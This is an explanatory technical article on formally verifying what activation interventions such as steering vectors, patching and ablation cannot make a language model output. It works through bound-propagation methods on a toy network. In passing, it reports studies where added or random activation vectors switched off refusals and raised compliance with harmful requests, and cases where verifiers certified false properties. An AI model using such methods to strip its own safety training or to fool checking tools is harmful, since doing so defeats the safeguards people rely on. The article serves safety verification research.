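# Proving what an activation intervention cannot make a neural network do

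## What would it mean to prove that an intervention cannot cause a behaviour?

A neural network computes its output in stages, and the numbers that pass from one stage to the next are its activations. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can change those numbers partway through a run. Such a change is called an activation intervention, and it can alter what the model writes without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). Researchers use interventions to find out which parts of a language model do what, and to push its answers towards a topic or a tone. Interventions can also undo safety training. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) cites earlier work in which a single added direction was enough to switch a chat model's refusals on or off.

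Researchers have learned most of what they know about interventions by trying them, which shows what an intervention can do. It is much harder to prove that no change of a given size, at a given place in the network, will produce a given output. Such a proof is a negative guarantee. The tools for it come from neural network verification, a field of computer science that has mostly studied whether a small change to an input, such as a picture, could flip a classifier's answer. Researchers can ask the same question about a change to the activations inside the network.

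### From text to a next token

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, open with the prompt "Rome is in", which a language model ought to continue with "Italy" and not with "France". Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer begins by splitting the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each. In GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, each vector has 1,600 entries. This vector is the first state of the token's residual stream, which every layer takes as input and adds to. Write x for the residual stream that enters a layer. In the form that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give, with the normalisation steps put back in, the layer computes

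x′ = x + attention(norm(x))

x″ = x′ + feedforward(norm(x′))

and hands x″ to the next layer. GPT-2-XL has 48 layers.

Attention is the only step at which tokens exchange information. Each layer has several attention heads, and for each token, a head computes a score against that token and every earlier one. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head also computes a vector from each of those positions, and it adds the weighted sum of these vectors to the token's residual stream. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Layer normalisation, the "norm" above, rescales a vector to a standard size before each block, so that the block responds mostly to the vector's direction. Zhang and colleagues leave normalisation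 out of their equations for simplicity, as interpretability researchers often do, but a proof about the actual model has to include it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A last softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The margin is the logit of "Italy" minus the logit of "France". Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, a margin of 3 makes "Italy" about twenty times as likely as "France".

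### Steering, patching and ablation

The best-known intervention adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made these steering vectors from pairs of prompts. For one vector, they ran the model on "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations at one layer from the "Love" activations, and multiplied the difference by a coefficient that sets the strength. Adding this vector changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In GPT-2-XL, adding a wedding vector at the most effective layer raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

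Patching replaces activations from one run of the model with activations from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves a component's output, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the same component's output with the saved values. If the logit of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome", the component carries information about the landmark. Ablation removes a component's contribution, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over a dataset.

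Each of these interventions is equivalent to adding a vector to the residual stream. Let o be the vector that a component normally adds. Zero ablation adds −o, mean ablation adds the component's average output minus o, and patching adds the saved output minus o. Steering with a vector v and coefficient α adds αv. So a guarantee that covers every added vector up to a certain length also covers any patch or ablation at the same place that changes the residual stream by no more than that length.

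### The claim as a formula

Fix a prompt and a layer. Let h be the residual stream at that layer, one vector per token, and let F be the rest of the network, from that layer to the logits. An intervention d has the same shape as h, with zeros at the tokens it leaves alone. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) cuts a language model in two in just this way, with a perturbation of limited length between the halves, in order to train models whose answers survive a rewording of the question. Write D for the intervention set, the collection of all interventions that the guarantee is to cover. The claim is then

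for every d in D: c · F(h + d) > 0

where c is a list with one entry per vocabulary token: 1 for "Italy", −1 for "France" and 0 elsewhere. The product c · F(h + d) is the margin after the intervention. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, the first verification method for this architecture, used the same linear form for changes to the vectors of input words.

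The formula specifies what is to be ruled out, and it covers rather little. A positive margin means that "France" cannot be the top-scoring token. A third token might still score higher than both, and ruling that out requires a separate claim for "Italy" against every other token in the vocabulary. If the model samples its next token from the probabilities, "France" can still appear, though less often than "Italy".

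The reachable set is the set of all outputs F(h + d) as d runs through D. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) gives the general rule that a system is safe if its reachable set has no point in common with the unsafe set. Here, the unsafe set is the set of all logits with a margin of zero or less. A method is sound if the claim is true whenever the method certifies it. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the claim or finds a d in D that violates it. When D is the ball of all vectors of length at most r, a method's certified radius is the largest r for which it proves the claim. A sound method's certified radius is never larger than the true safe radius, and it is often smaller.

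If F were linear, the margin would be m + g · d, where m is the margin without any intervention and g contains the margin's sensitivity to each entry of h. The most harmful intervention of length r at one token points in the opposite direction to g at that token, and it lowers the margin by r times the length of g there. If m = 3 and g has length 1.5 at that token, every intervention there shorter than 2 leaves the margin positive, and the most harmful one of length 2 brings it to zero. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) computes exact reachable intervals for a similar case, a small linear classifier that processes a text word by word. No such formula exists for a transformer, which multiplies activations by one another in attention and divides by them in normalisation. Finding the exact minimum margin is NP-hard even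 for simple networks, as Shi and colleagues note, so practical methods compute a lower bound instead, and the proof succeeds only if that bound is positive.

### One vector, a set of vectors, all prompts

Testing one vector on one prompt requires no proof, because we can add the vector, run the model and look at the logits. A claim about every d in D needs a proof, since even a short line segment contains more vectors than anyone could run. Such a proof covers all the vectors in D, including those nobody has thought of yet, whether an attacker computed them in advance for general use or tailored them to this prompt.

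The claim above concerns only one prompt. To extend it to all prompts, we would put a second "for every" in front, and h would change with each prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^89 prompts of nineteen tokens, too many to check one by one. Experiments do not establish the claim for all prompts either. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against applying patching results to prompts outside the distribution the experimenter used.

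A proof about all prompts does not cover steering, because steering can produce internal states that no prompt produces. Mishra and colleagues proved that, for transformers with the usual smooth activation functions, a steered state matches the state of some real prompt with probability zero, since prompts are countable while the space of activations is continuous. Their theorem concerns only exact matches, so a prompt could still come near. A guarantee about steering can, however, cover some other prompts. F depends on the prompt only through h, so a guarantee for a ball at every token also holds for any other prompt of the same length whose activations at that layer fall inside the ball.

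### Four intervention sets

The answer now depends on D, so the table compares four choices of D at a single layer of GPT-2-XL, for the nineteen-token prompt that Stoehr and colleagues use when they count parameters. The last column gives the lowest possible margin in the imaginary linear case.

| Intervention set | What may vary | Free numbers | Lowest margin if F were linear |
|---|---|---|---|
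| One direction v, capped coefficient | α between −a and a, with d = αv | 1 | m − a∣g·v∣ |
| Subspace of k dimensions | any d in the subspace of length at most r | k | m − r × length of g's projection onto the subspace |
| Ball at one token | any vector of length at most r at that token | 1,600 | m − r × length of g at that token |
| Ball at every token | a separate vector of length at most r at each token | 30,400 | m − r × sum of the lengths of g over all tokens |

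A single direction suits someone who worries about one known steering vector and wants to know how far its coefficient can safely go. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), a study of self-driving software, bounds how far a disturbance of varying strength can move a car's steering. It cuts the range of strengths into narrow pieces because bounds grow looser as the set gets wider. One can cut the range of α in the same way, but not the larger sets: halving the range of each of 1,600 coordinates already gives 2^1600 pieces. A certificate for v also doesn't cover a vector that points in a slightly different direction.

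Subspaces lie in between. Some editing methods are restricted to a subspace by design. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), for example, describes representation fine-tuning as restricted to a low-rank subspace of the hidden representation. A guarantee over that subspace would cover any edit the method could make there, up to the stated size.

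A ball limits only the vector's length and assumes nothing about where the vector came from. The ball at every token comes closest to how people steer in practice, since Mishra and colleagues define steering as adding a vector at all positions, including those of tokens the model has just generated. But ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere, whereas this set allows nineteen unrelated vectors, each chosen to reduce the margin as much as possible. In the linear case, a shared vector can reduce the margin by up to r times the length of the summed sensitivities, which may largely cancel. Separate vectors can reduce it by up to r times the sum of the sensitivities' lengths. This kind of sum also appears beyond the toy example, in Shi and colleagues' method, which ends with a linear lower bound on the network and subtracts such a sum over the perturbed positions. If an attacker may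 also intervene at all 48 layers, they can choose 1,459,200 numbers, compared with 912 if they may only scale the existing vector at each layer and token.

A larger D makes a guarantee more useful but harder to prove, because it lowers the worst margin and usually loosens the bounds.

### Why a failed search proves nothing

A verifier that cannot compute the reachable set can compute a larger set that contains it, which *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) calls an overapproximation. The larger set includes every output that an intervention in D can produce, so if none of its outputs has a margin of zero or less, no intervention in D can produce such an output. The extra outputs don't invalidate a successful proof, but they make a proof attempt more likely to fail.

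Sampling errs in the opposite direction, because the outputs of a thousand trial interventions are only a subset of the reachable set and may miss the bad output. This problem is worse in high dimensions than intuition suggests. In the linear example, with a margin of 3, a sensitivity of length 1.5 and interventions of length 4 allowed at one token, the worst intervention lowers the margin to −3, so the claim is false. But a random vector of the same length in 1,600 dimensions typically changes the margin by only about 0.15, a fortieth of the maximum change, and has less than a one in 10^100 chance of bringing the margin below zero.

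Measurements on real models can show the same dependence on direction. In a Llama model, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors of equal length on a scale where 1 is the effect of patching in the target activations through all later layers. The steering vector for the task scored 0.824, a steering vector for another task −0.028 and a random direction −0.316. In the second model the choice of vector mattered much less, with 0.544 for the task's own vector and 0.612 to 0.665 for three alternatives, so the pattern cannot be assumed in other models. Statistical methods such as *GenCtrl* (2026), which estimates the reachable sets of generative models from sampled runs, can give an error rate for their estimates. That rate applies to the distribution the samples came from, and an attacker need not draw from that distribution.

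A directed search that follows the gradient downhill does much better than random draws and would solve the linear example in one step, but it can still miss a counterexample. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at certain chosen points and robust answers nearby, then discarded every case in which a strong attack found the planted point. That left 206 known counterexamples that standard searches do not find, and even one would be enough to show that a failed search does not prove there is no counterexample. Because the networks were trained to contain these points, the benchmark does not measure how often searches miss counterexamples that arise by accident.

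### Proved, refuted, undecided

A verifier can return three results. "Proved" means that its lower bound on the margin is positive across all of D. "Refuted" means that it has found a counterexample, a d in D for which the margin is zero or below. Otherwise the claim stays undecided, because time ran out or the bounds were too loose. *FAME* (2026) describes the case of loose bounds as a "don't know" state, in which the property may well be true but the verifier cannot show it. Suppose the true worst margin is 0.8. A lower bound of 0.2 would prove the claim, but a lower bound of −0.5 would leave it undecided, without showing that a harmful intervention exists.

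Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use a slightly narrower definition of completeness, under which a method need only answer "true" whenever the claim is true. They point out that a plain search for counterexamples is complete in this sense if it answers "true" whenever it finds none, because it never rejects a true claim. However, such a search is not sound, and a negative guarantee needs soundness.

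In the field's annual competition, a tool earns ten points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, earns none for an undecided case, and loses 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must support it with a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network to check the output.

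A refutation of a steering guarantee is easier to check than a proof. Anyone can add the refuting vector to the model, but trusting a proof means trusting the verifier's mathematics and code. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported verifying every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, but the result was later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Counterexamples planted by Zhou and colleagues exposed bugs in Marabou and two other leading verifiers, NeuralSAT and the 2026 competition winner, α,β-CROWN. Even a verifier without bugs usually proves its claim for the network in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes when real hardware rounds sums in a particular order, and every verifier they tested certified properties that the running network did not have.

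## How much do small interventions change a model's output when measured?

A successful intervention limits the radius that anyone can prove safe. Suppose a researcher finds a vector of length 5 that makes "France" overtake "Italy". Every ball of radius 5 or more at that place contains the vector, so no sound method will certify that "Italy" stays ahead throughout any of those balls. The true safe radius lies between the largest radius anyone has proved and the length of the shortest counterexample anyone has found.

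This ceiling applies only to the same prompt, layer, tokens and specification, and it can be far too high. In the linear example above, a vector of length 2 can bring the margin to zero. Random directions are typically a fortieth as effective, so someone who tried only those would need a length of around 80, and might conclude that a proof could cover vectors up to that length when the limit is 2.

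### How long is a steering vector?

Whether a length of 5 is large or small depends on the norm (length) of the activation itself. Turner and colleagues compared vector and activation norms for a vector built from "Anger" minus "Calm" at layer 20 of GPT-2-XL. At a coefficient of 10, which made the completions angry, the vector was nearly ten times as long as the residual stream it changed. They estimated that after normalisation about 90% of the stream came from the steering vector and the rest from the prompt. A certificate for a radius of a tenth of the stream's norm would be far too small to cover this vector.

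Much steering is gentler. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) steered seven models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, so that the cosine of the angle between the activation and the steering direction was between 0.1 and 0.7. If the activation starts at right angles to the steering direction, reaching a cosine of γ requires adding a vector γ/√(1 − γ²) times as long as the activation. This ratio is 0.1 for a cosine of 0.1, 0.58 for 0.5 and 0.98 for 0.7.

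Adding a vector also lengthens the activation, by about 40% in the last case. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the concepts they studied lay almost entirely in the activation's direction, but that its norm affected fluency. At a cosine of 0.7, stretching the activation by 20% barely changed the steering effect but lowered perplexity, the usual measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8 on ordinary text. A ball includes changes in both angle and norm, so a guarantee need not separate them. But norms vary between texts, much more in Gemma than in most Llama and Qwen models, so a ball with the same absolute radius for every activation would allow a much larger relative change to some than to others.

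### Random directions and chosen ones

In 2023, Turner and colleagues also tested how GPT-2-XL responds to random vectors scaled to the length of the anger vector. At a coefficient of 1, a little under one activation norm, they saw no change in the character of the completions. At a coefficient of 10, the outputs shifted noticeably but stayed about as coherent as before. Over dozens of prompts, the anger vector changed the next-token probabilities less than a random vector did. A steering vector can evidently be effective without causing a large overall change, so a test that measures only the overall change may miss the change a specification rules out.

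Newer models show the same gap between random and chosen directions. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reworded multiple-choice questions so that models got them wrong, then pushed the activations back towards those of the original wording. This repaired 16 of 37 wrong answers. Vectors of the same size taken from other questions with the same correct letter succeeded in 10 of 148 attempts, and random vectors in none of 148. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether models could report where in a text a vector had entered their activations. With random vectors, three models gave the right position in 0%, 0.8% and 6.7% of trials, far less often than with concept vectors of equal length.

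Trained refusals are less robust than these results suggest. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) reports that random vectors of 0.75 to 2 times the average activation norm raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that optimised perturbations usually weaken refusals more than random ones. For the prompts and models affected, the first result shows that the smallest vector that produces compliance is at most twice the average activation norm. It sets no lower limit, because a shorter vector in a better direction might have the same effect.

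### Flat regions with sharp edges

Random vectors may have so little effect because trained models absorb small changes. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) used pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very", which the model continues with "quiet", and the same prompt with "very" replaced by "in", which it continues with "a". They moved the last token's activation after the first layer in a straight line from its value in one prompt to its value in the other. The output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The difference between the logits of "quiet" and "a" changed in a similar way.

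They called the flat stretches stable regions. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models (up to 7 billion parameters) and later in training, while untrained models gave nearly straight lines. They saw similar results in several other model families, though not in Gemma. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) describes a comparable threshold in behaviour. Models answered easy comprehension questions perfectly until the noise in their activations passed a certain strength.

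The far end of such a line gives an upper bound on the certified radius without any search. The two prompts differ only in their last token, so if we replace that token's activation with its value from the second prompt, the model continues exactly as it would on the second prompt and prefers "a". The certified radius for "quiet" against "a" must therefore be smaller than the distance between the two activations. The jump comes partway along the line, which lowers the bound further. Any other last word that makes the model prefer "a" to "quiet" gives another upper bound, and the lowest of these is the tightest.

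Stable regions extend further in some directions than in others. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations at an early layer towards various directions and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the network passed a threshold. Rotating by an angle α moves the activation by 2 sin(α/2) times its norm, so a 60-degree rotation moves it by one norm. When they measured the response by the change in next-token probabilities, the most and least sensitive directions differed by a factor of up to about 70.

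They also blended pairs of directions, each built from contrasting prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". If the model responded only to the overall size of a change, an even blend of two equally sensitive directions would reach the threshold at the same angle as either alone. Their fitted curves, which held across six models, imply that the blend must go about 5% further, measured by the sine of the angle. This suggests that models are especially sensitive to particular directions, though the effect is small compared with the seventyfold spread. Their threshold is based on distances between internal states, not a change of token, so these angles do not set upper limits.

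### The curvature study

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for the sensitive directions by calculation. They chose a target token whose appearance at the start of the response signals the wanted behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The behavioural loss L(v) is the average, over a set of prompts, of −log p, where p is the target token's probability when the steering vector is v. They then estimated the matrix of its second derivatives,

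H = ∂²L / ∂v∂v

which has one row and one column for each entry of v. Each eigenvector of H is a direction in activation space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along that direction. They called the 15 directions with the largest curvature, positive or negative, the sharp directions.

The largest part of H is usually the average of α² JᵀSJ, where α is the steering coefficient, J is the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation), and S depends only on the model's output probabilities. So the sharp directions are mostly those where the later layers turn a small change in the activation into a large change in the logits.

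The study covered 36 conditions, using one model each from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, four behaviours, and three layers per model and behaviour. The largest estimated curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest. The sharp directions held only 1 to 5% of the steering vector's squared norm, or 10 to 22% of its length. This is still more than the roughly 0.4% of squared norm that a random vector would have in any 15 dimensions of these models.

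Azizi and colleagues' main claim is that steering along the sharp directions reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions. They count an input as reversed if, at the first generated token, the target token is less probable than a chosen opposite token. The reversal rate, which is the share of such inputs averaged over ten steering strengths, ranged from 53% to 100%. But the definition includes no comparison with the unsteered model, so inputs that already favoured the opposite token count too. Steering along random directions also gave rates of 60 to 86% in most conditions, so the lower rates are unremarkable. The interventions were also not small, because the sharp part of the steering vector was scaled back up before being added.

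A rate near 100% at the first token does not determine the whole response. On refusal, the sharp vector scored 97 to 100% in Qwen and Llama, which should mean it suppresses refusals. But in full responses to harmless requests, steering with the sharp part alone made both models refuse 95 to 97% of the time.

A second experiment is better evidence about small changes. In Llama, the sharp part made up 2.6% of the steering vector's squared norm, so removing it changed the vector by about a sixth of its length. This reduced the gap between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities, measured as the text grew, by a factor of three to four. However, the model was already strongly steered, and a guarantee usually starts from the unsteered state. H is also an average over prompts, while a certified radius applies to one prompt. The study therefore shows how unevenly sensitivity is spread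 over directions, but it does not give an upper limit for any particular claim.

### Directions with no first-order effect

At the other extreme are directions that seem to do nothing. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the first-order approximation

F(h + v) ≈ F(h) + Jv

where F, as before, is the rest of the network. The null space of J consists of all vectors w with Jw = 0. For any such w, J(v + w) = Jv, so to first order v and v + w produce the same logits. If the null space contains anything besides zero, infinitely many steering vectors share the same first-order effect, and nobody can tell from the outputs which of them represents the concept.

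This offers limited reassurance for a guarantee about a single margin. The first-order change in the margin is g · d, which is zero for every direction d at right angles to g. In GPT-2-XL, those directions span 1,599 of the 1,600 dimensions at one token, but the worst case depends on the remaining one. Leaving every logit unchanged is a stronger condition, and J may have no nonzero null space because it has more rows than columns. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many directions have effects small enough to count as zero.

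Their evidence for this is indirect because they did not compute the null space of J. They estimated its size from how activations vary across 200 prompts, and they acknowledge that this variation may not reflect the null space. Azizi and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it does. In a Qwen model, they found almost no overlap between the directions in which activations varied most and those of highest curvature.

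Venkatesh and Kurapath also added random vectors at right angles to a steering vector and scored the resulting text for traits such as formality and politeness. The average differences in score were negligible by the usual statistical convention. But when the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it moved the logits between 54% and 105% as far as steering had. Two interventions can therefore produce text with nearly the same formality score and still produce different margins.

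Even an exact null space would not give a proof for larger steps. J describes the network at one activation, and it changes with the prompt and as the activation moves. Suppose the margin is

3 + g · d − 0.03 (n · d)²

where n is a direction of length 1 at right angles to g. Moving along n has no first-order effect. A step of length 1 lowers the margin only to 2.97, but a step of length 10 brings it to zero. Nothing in the first derivative at the starting point reveals the 0.03. The lines that Janiak and colleagues traced behave in a similar way, with a slope close to zero at the start and a different prediction at the end. Bounds built from derivatives have to limit such higher-order terms, or the slope itself, across the whole intervention set.

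## How does a verifier bound everything a set of interventions can do?

A verification tool takes a network, a set of inputs and a claim about the outputs. To check a claim about interventions at layer 20, a researcher runs the prompt up to layer 20, saves the activations h, and gives the tool the remaining layers F as if they were the whole network. The inputs are all vectors h + d with d in the intervention set D. The tool doesn't have to bound the earlier layers, because the intervention doesn't affect them, so later interventions leave fewer layers to bound.

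Narrower intervention sets need only one more layer at the front. If D consists of multiples of a single steering vector v, the input is the coefficient α, and a linear layer turns it into h + αv. For a k-dimensional subspace, the input is k coefficients. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a network as a computation graph, a chart of elementary operations that may have several inputs. Interventions at several layers at once can therefore be handled by making each added vector a separate input at its own layer.

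### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose the activation has only two entries, h = (2, 1), and an intervention adds u to the first and v to the second, each between −e and e. The rest of the network has two neurons, whose inputs are

z₁ = h₁ − h₂ = (2 + u) − (1 + v) = 1 + u − v

z₂ = h₁ + h₂ − 2 = (2 + u) + (1 + v) − 2 = 1 + u + v

Each neuron applies the ReLU function (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. So a₁ = max(0, z₁) and a₂ = max(0, z₂), and the margin is

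m = a₁ − a₂ + 1.5

Without an intervention both neurons output 1, and the margin is 1.5.

In a network this small, we can find the worst case directly. The two neurons' inputs differ by z₂ − z₁ = 2v, which is at most 2e. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so a₂ − a₁ is also at most 2e, and the margin is at least 1.5 − 2e. For e up to 1, the intervention u = 0, v = e reaches this value, because both inputs stay at zero or above. The margin therefore stays positive as long as e is below 0.75, the true safe radius. The methods below differ in how much of that radius they can prove safe.

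Limiting each entry of a vector separately gives a square in two dimensions and a box in higher dimensions. The ball from the earlier sections instead limits the length of the whole vector. A box with limit e contains the ball of radius e, but in the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2-XL it also contains vectors of length 40e.

### Intervals

Interval propagation replaces every number in the network with a range. At e = 0.5, h₁ lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and h₂ between 0.5 and 1.5. The ranges of the neurons' inputs follow:

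z₁ is between 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 and 2.5 − 0.5 = 2

z₂ is between 1.5 + 0.5 − 2 = 0 and 2.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 2

ReLU doesn't change either range. The interval lower bound on the margin combines the smallest a₁ with the largest a₂, which gives 0 − 2 + 1.5 = −0.5. The true minimum is 0.5, so the claim holds, but the interval bound is too loose to prove it.

The bound is too low because it combines two different interventions. a₁ falls to 0 only when u = −0.5 and v = 0.5, while a₂ rises to 2 only when u = 0.5 and v = 0.5. No intervention has both values of u, but the separate ranges for the two neurons don't record that they share the same u. For the same reason, intervals give a lower bound of 0.5 when only u may change, even though z₁ and z₂ are then equal, so the neurons cancel and the margin is always 1.5.

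For e up to 0.5, the interval bound is 1.5 − 4e, so the certified radius is 0.375, half the true radius. In a deeper network, the next layer would start from ranges that are already too wide and widen them further.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps a formula, whereas intervals keep only two numbers. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known version, CROWN, for changes to a network's input. CROWN produces a linear function of the intervention, and the margin is never lower than that function.

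CROWN first needs a range [L, U] for the input z of each neuron. If L is zero or more, the neuron is on throughout the intervention set and a = z. If U is zero or less, the neuron is off and a = 0. In both cases the neuron is already linear, or "stable". A neuron whose range includes both signs is unstable, and CROWN encloses it between two lines:

s · z ≤ a ≤ U/(U − L) · (z − L)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve over the range. The lower line passes through zero, and its slope s can be any number from 0 to 1. The method then works backwards from the margin, replacing each neuron with the line that gives the worst case, which is the lower line if the neuron raises the margin and the upper line if it reduces it. The final formula contains only the entries of the intervention, and its minimum over a box or a ball is easy to calculate.

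At e = 0.5 both neurons have the range [0, 2], so they are stable and no relaxation is necessary:

m = z₁ − z₂ + 1.5 = 1.5 − 2v

The u that misled the interval method has cancelled. The minimum is at v = 0.5 and equals 0.5, which is exact.

At e = 0.7 both ranges grow to [−0.4, 2.4], and both neurons become unstable. The upper line has slope 2.4/2.8 = 6/7. The first neuron raises the margin and takes its lower line, and the second takes its upper line:

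m ≥ s · z₁ − (6/7)(z₂ + 0.4) + 1.5

= s + 0.3 + (s − 6/7)u − (s + 6/7)v

The bound depends on the slope s. With s = 1 the formula becomes 1.3 + u/7 − 13v/7. Its minimum over the square is at u = −0.7, v = 0.7, where it equals 1.3 − 0.1 − 1.3 = −0.1. With s = 0 the minimum is −0.9, the same as the interval bound. The best choice is s = 6/7, for which u cancels again and the minimum is 1.157 − 1.2, or about −0.043. The claim is still undecided because this bound is negative, although the true minimum is 0.1.

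Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for a good one without risking soundness. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses gradient ascent to adjust all the slopes at once. In deep networks, better slopes in early layers also narrow the ranges [L, U] used to set the lines in later layers. The example has only one layer of neurons, and its ranges are already exact, so −0.043 is the best bound that adjusting the slope can give.

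Linear bounds are also quick to compute. According to Li and colleagues, the backward pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient calculation. In 2018, CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

The shape of the intervention set also affects the bound. With a disc of radius 0.7 instead of the square, u − v and u + v are at most 0.99 in absolute value, so both neurons stay on and the linear bound gives the exact minimum of 0.1 at once. For vectors of limited length, it is therefore better to give the verifier the ball itself than a box around it.

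Language models seldom use plain ReLU. The feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 use GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape. CROWN was designed to handle such curves. It encloses functions like tanh and the sigmoid between tangents and chords, and its successors do the same for GELU. Attention and layer normalisation also have linear bounds, though much looser ones.

### Zonotopes and star sets

Other tools work forwards and carry a description of the whole reachable set from layer to layer. A zonotope is a set made of a centre plus fixed vectors, each multiplied by a noise term that varies freely between −1 and 1. At e = 0.7 the square of interventions is a zonotope with two noise terms, u = 0.7ε₁ and v = 0.7ε₂. The neurons' inputs are then

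z₁ = 1 + 0.7ε₁ − 0.7ε₂

z₂ = 1 + 0.7ε₁ + 0.7ε₂

and the shared ε₁ records what the intervals lost. At an unstable ReLU, the zonotope method encloses the curve in a band between two parallel lines, here with slope 6/7, and adds a new noise term for the position within the band:

a₁ = (6/7)z₁ + 0.171 + 0.171ε₃

a₂ = (6/7)z₂ + 0.171 + 0.171ε₄

When we subtract, ε₁ cancels and the margin is 1.5 − 1.2ε₂ + 0.171ε₃ − 0.171ε₄. Its minimum is again −0.043. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, explain that a zonotope corresponds to linear bounds whose upper and lower lines have the same slope. In this example that slope is also the best one, but in general CROWN is tighter because it can choose the slope.

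Working forwards has an advantage when there are many claims about one intervention set, such as those comparing "Italy" with every other token, because the verifier can check them all with one zonotope over the logits. Backward linear bounds need a separate calculation for each margin, although a GPU can run many of these in parallel.

A star set can describe a shape with one corner cut off, which a zonotope cannot do because it is symmetric about its centre. Both consist of a centre plus multiples of fixed vectors, but in a star set the multipliers must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. At an unstable ReLU, a verifier can therefore cut the star in two, keeping the part with z ≥ 0 as it is and setting z to zero in the part with z < 0. This loses no accuracy, but the number of stars can double at every unstable neuron. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list NNV and nnenum as tools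 built on star sets, and CORA and PyRAT as tools built on zonotopes, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

NNV can use exact stars to construct the complete set of counterexamples. In the example at e = 1, that set is the part of the square where v ≥ 0.75 and u + v ≥ 0.5. For a steering problem, the set would contain every intervention that violates the guarantee.

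To limit the number of stars, a verifier can leave the star unsplit and add a variable a with three inequalities: a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a below the upper line. These enclose the ReLU curve in a triangle. The verifier then finds the smallest margin by solving a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve efficiently. At e = 0.7, the minimum is at u = −0.3 and v = 0.7, where z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1.4. The true a₂ is 1.4, but the triangle allows values up to (6/7) × 1.8 = 1.543, so the bound is again 0 − 1.543 + 1.5 = −0.043.

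### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

These methods agree because they meet the same limit. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU curve over a given range, so no method that encloses each neuron separately in a convex region can do better than the triangle does. Salman and colleagues proved that this limit also applies to a family of methods that had looked different, which bound the margin through the dual optimisation problem. They called it the convex relaxation barrier. In the example, the best bound for e between 0.5 and 1 works out as

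1/(4e) + 1 − 2e

which reaches zero at e = 0.683. Radii between 0.683 and 0.75 are safe, but no method of this kind can certify them.

To find out how much the barrier matters in larger networks, they solved the best possible relaxation for classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, which took more than 22 processor-years. On digit networks trained normally or against attacks, the certified radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest attack they found. Part of that gap could come from weak attacks, and they measured the radii on only ten images per dataset. A comparison with an exact solver doesn't depend on the strength of the attacks. For one network trained against attacks, the best relaxation failed to certify 61.6% of the test images, while the exact solver, with an hour per image, failed on only 34.4%. At least 27% of the images were therefore provably safe, but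 the relaxation could not certify them.

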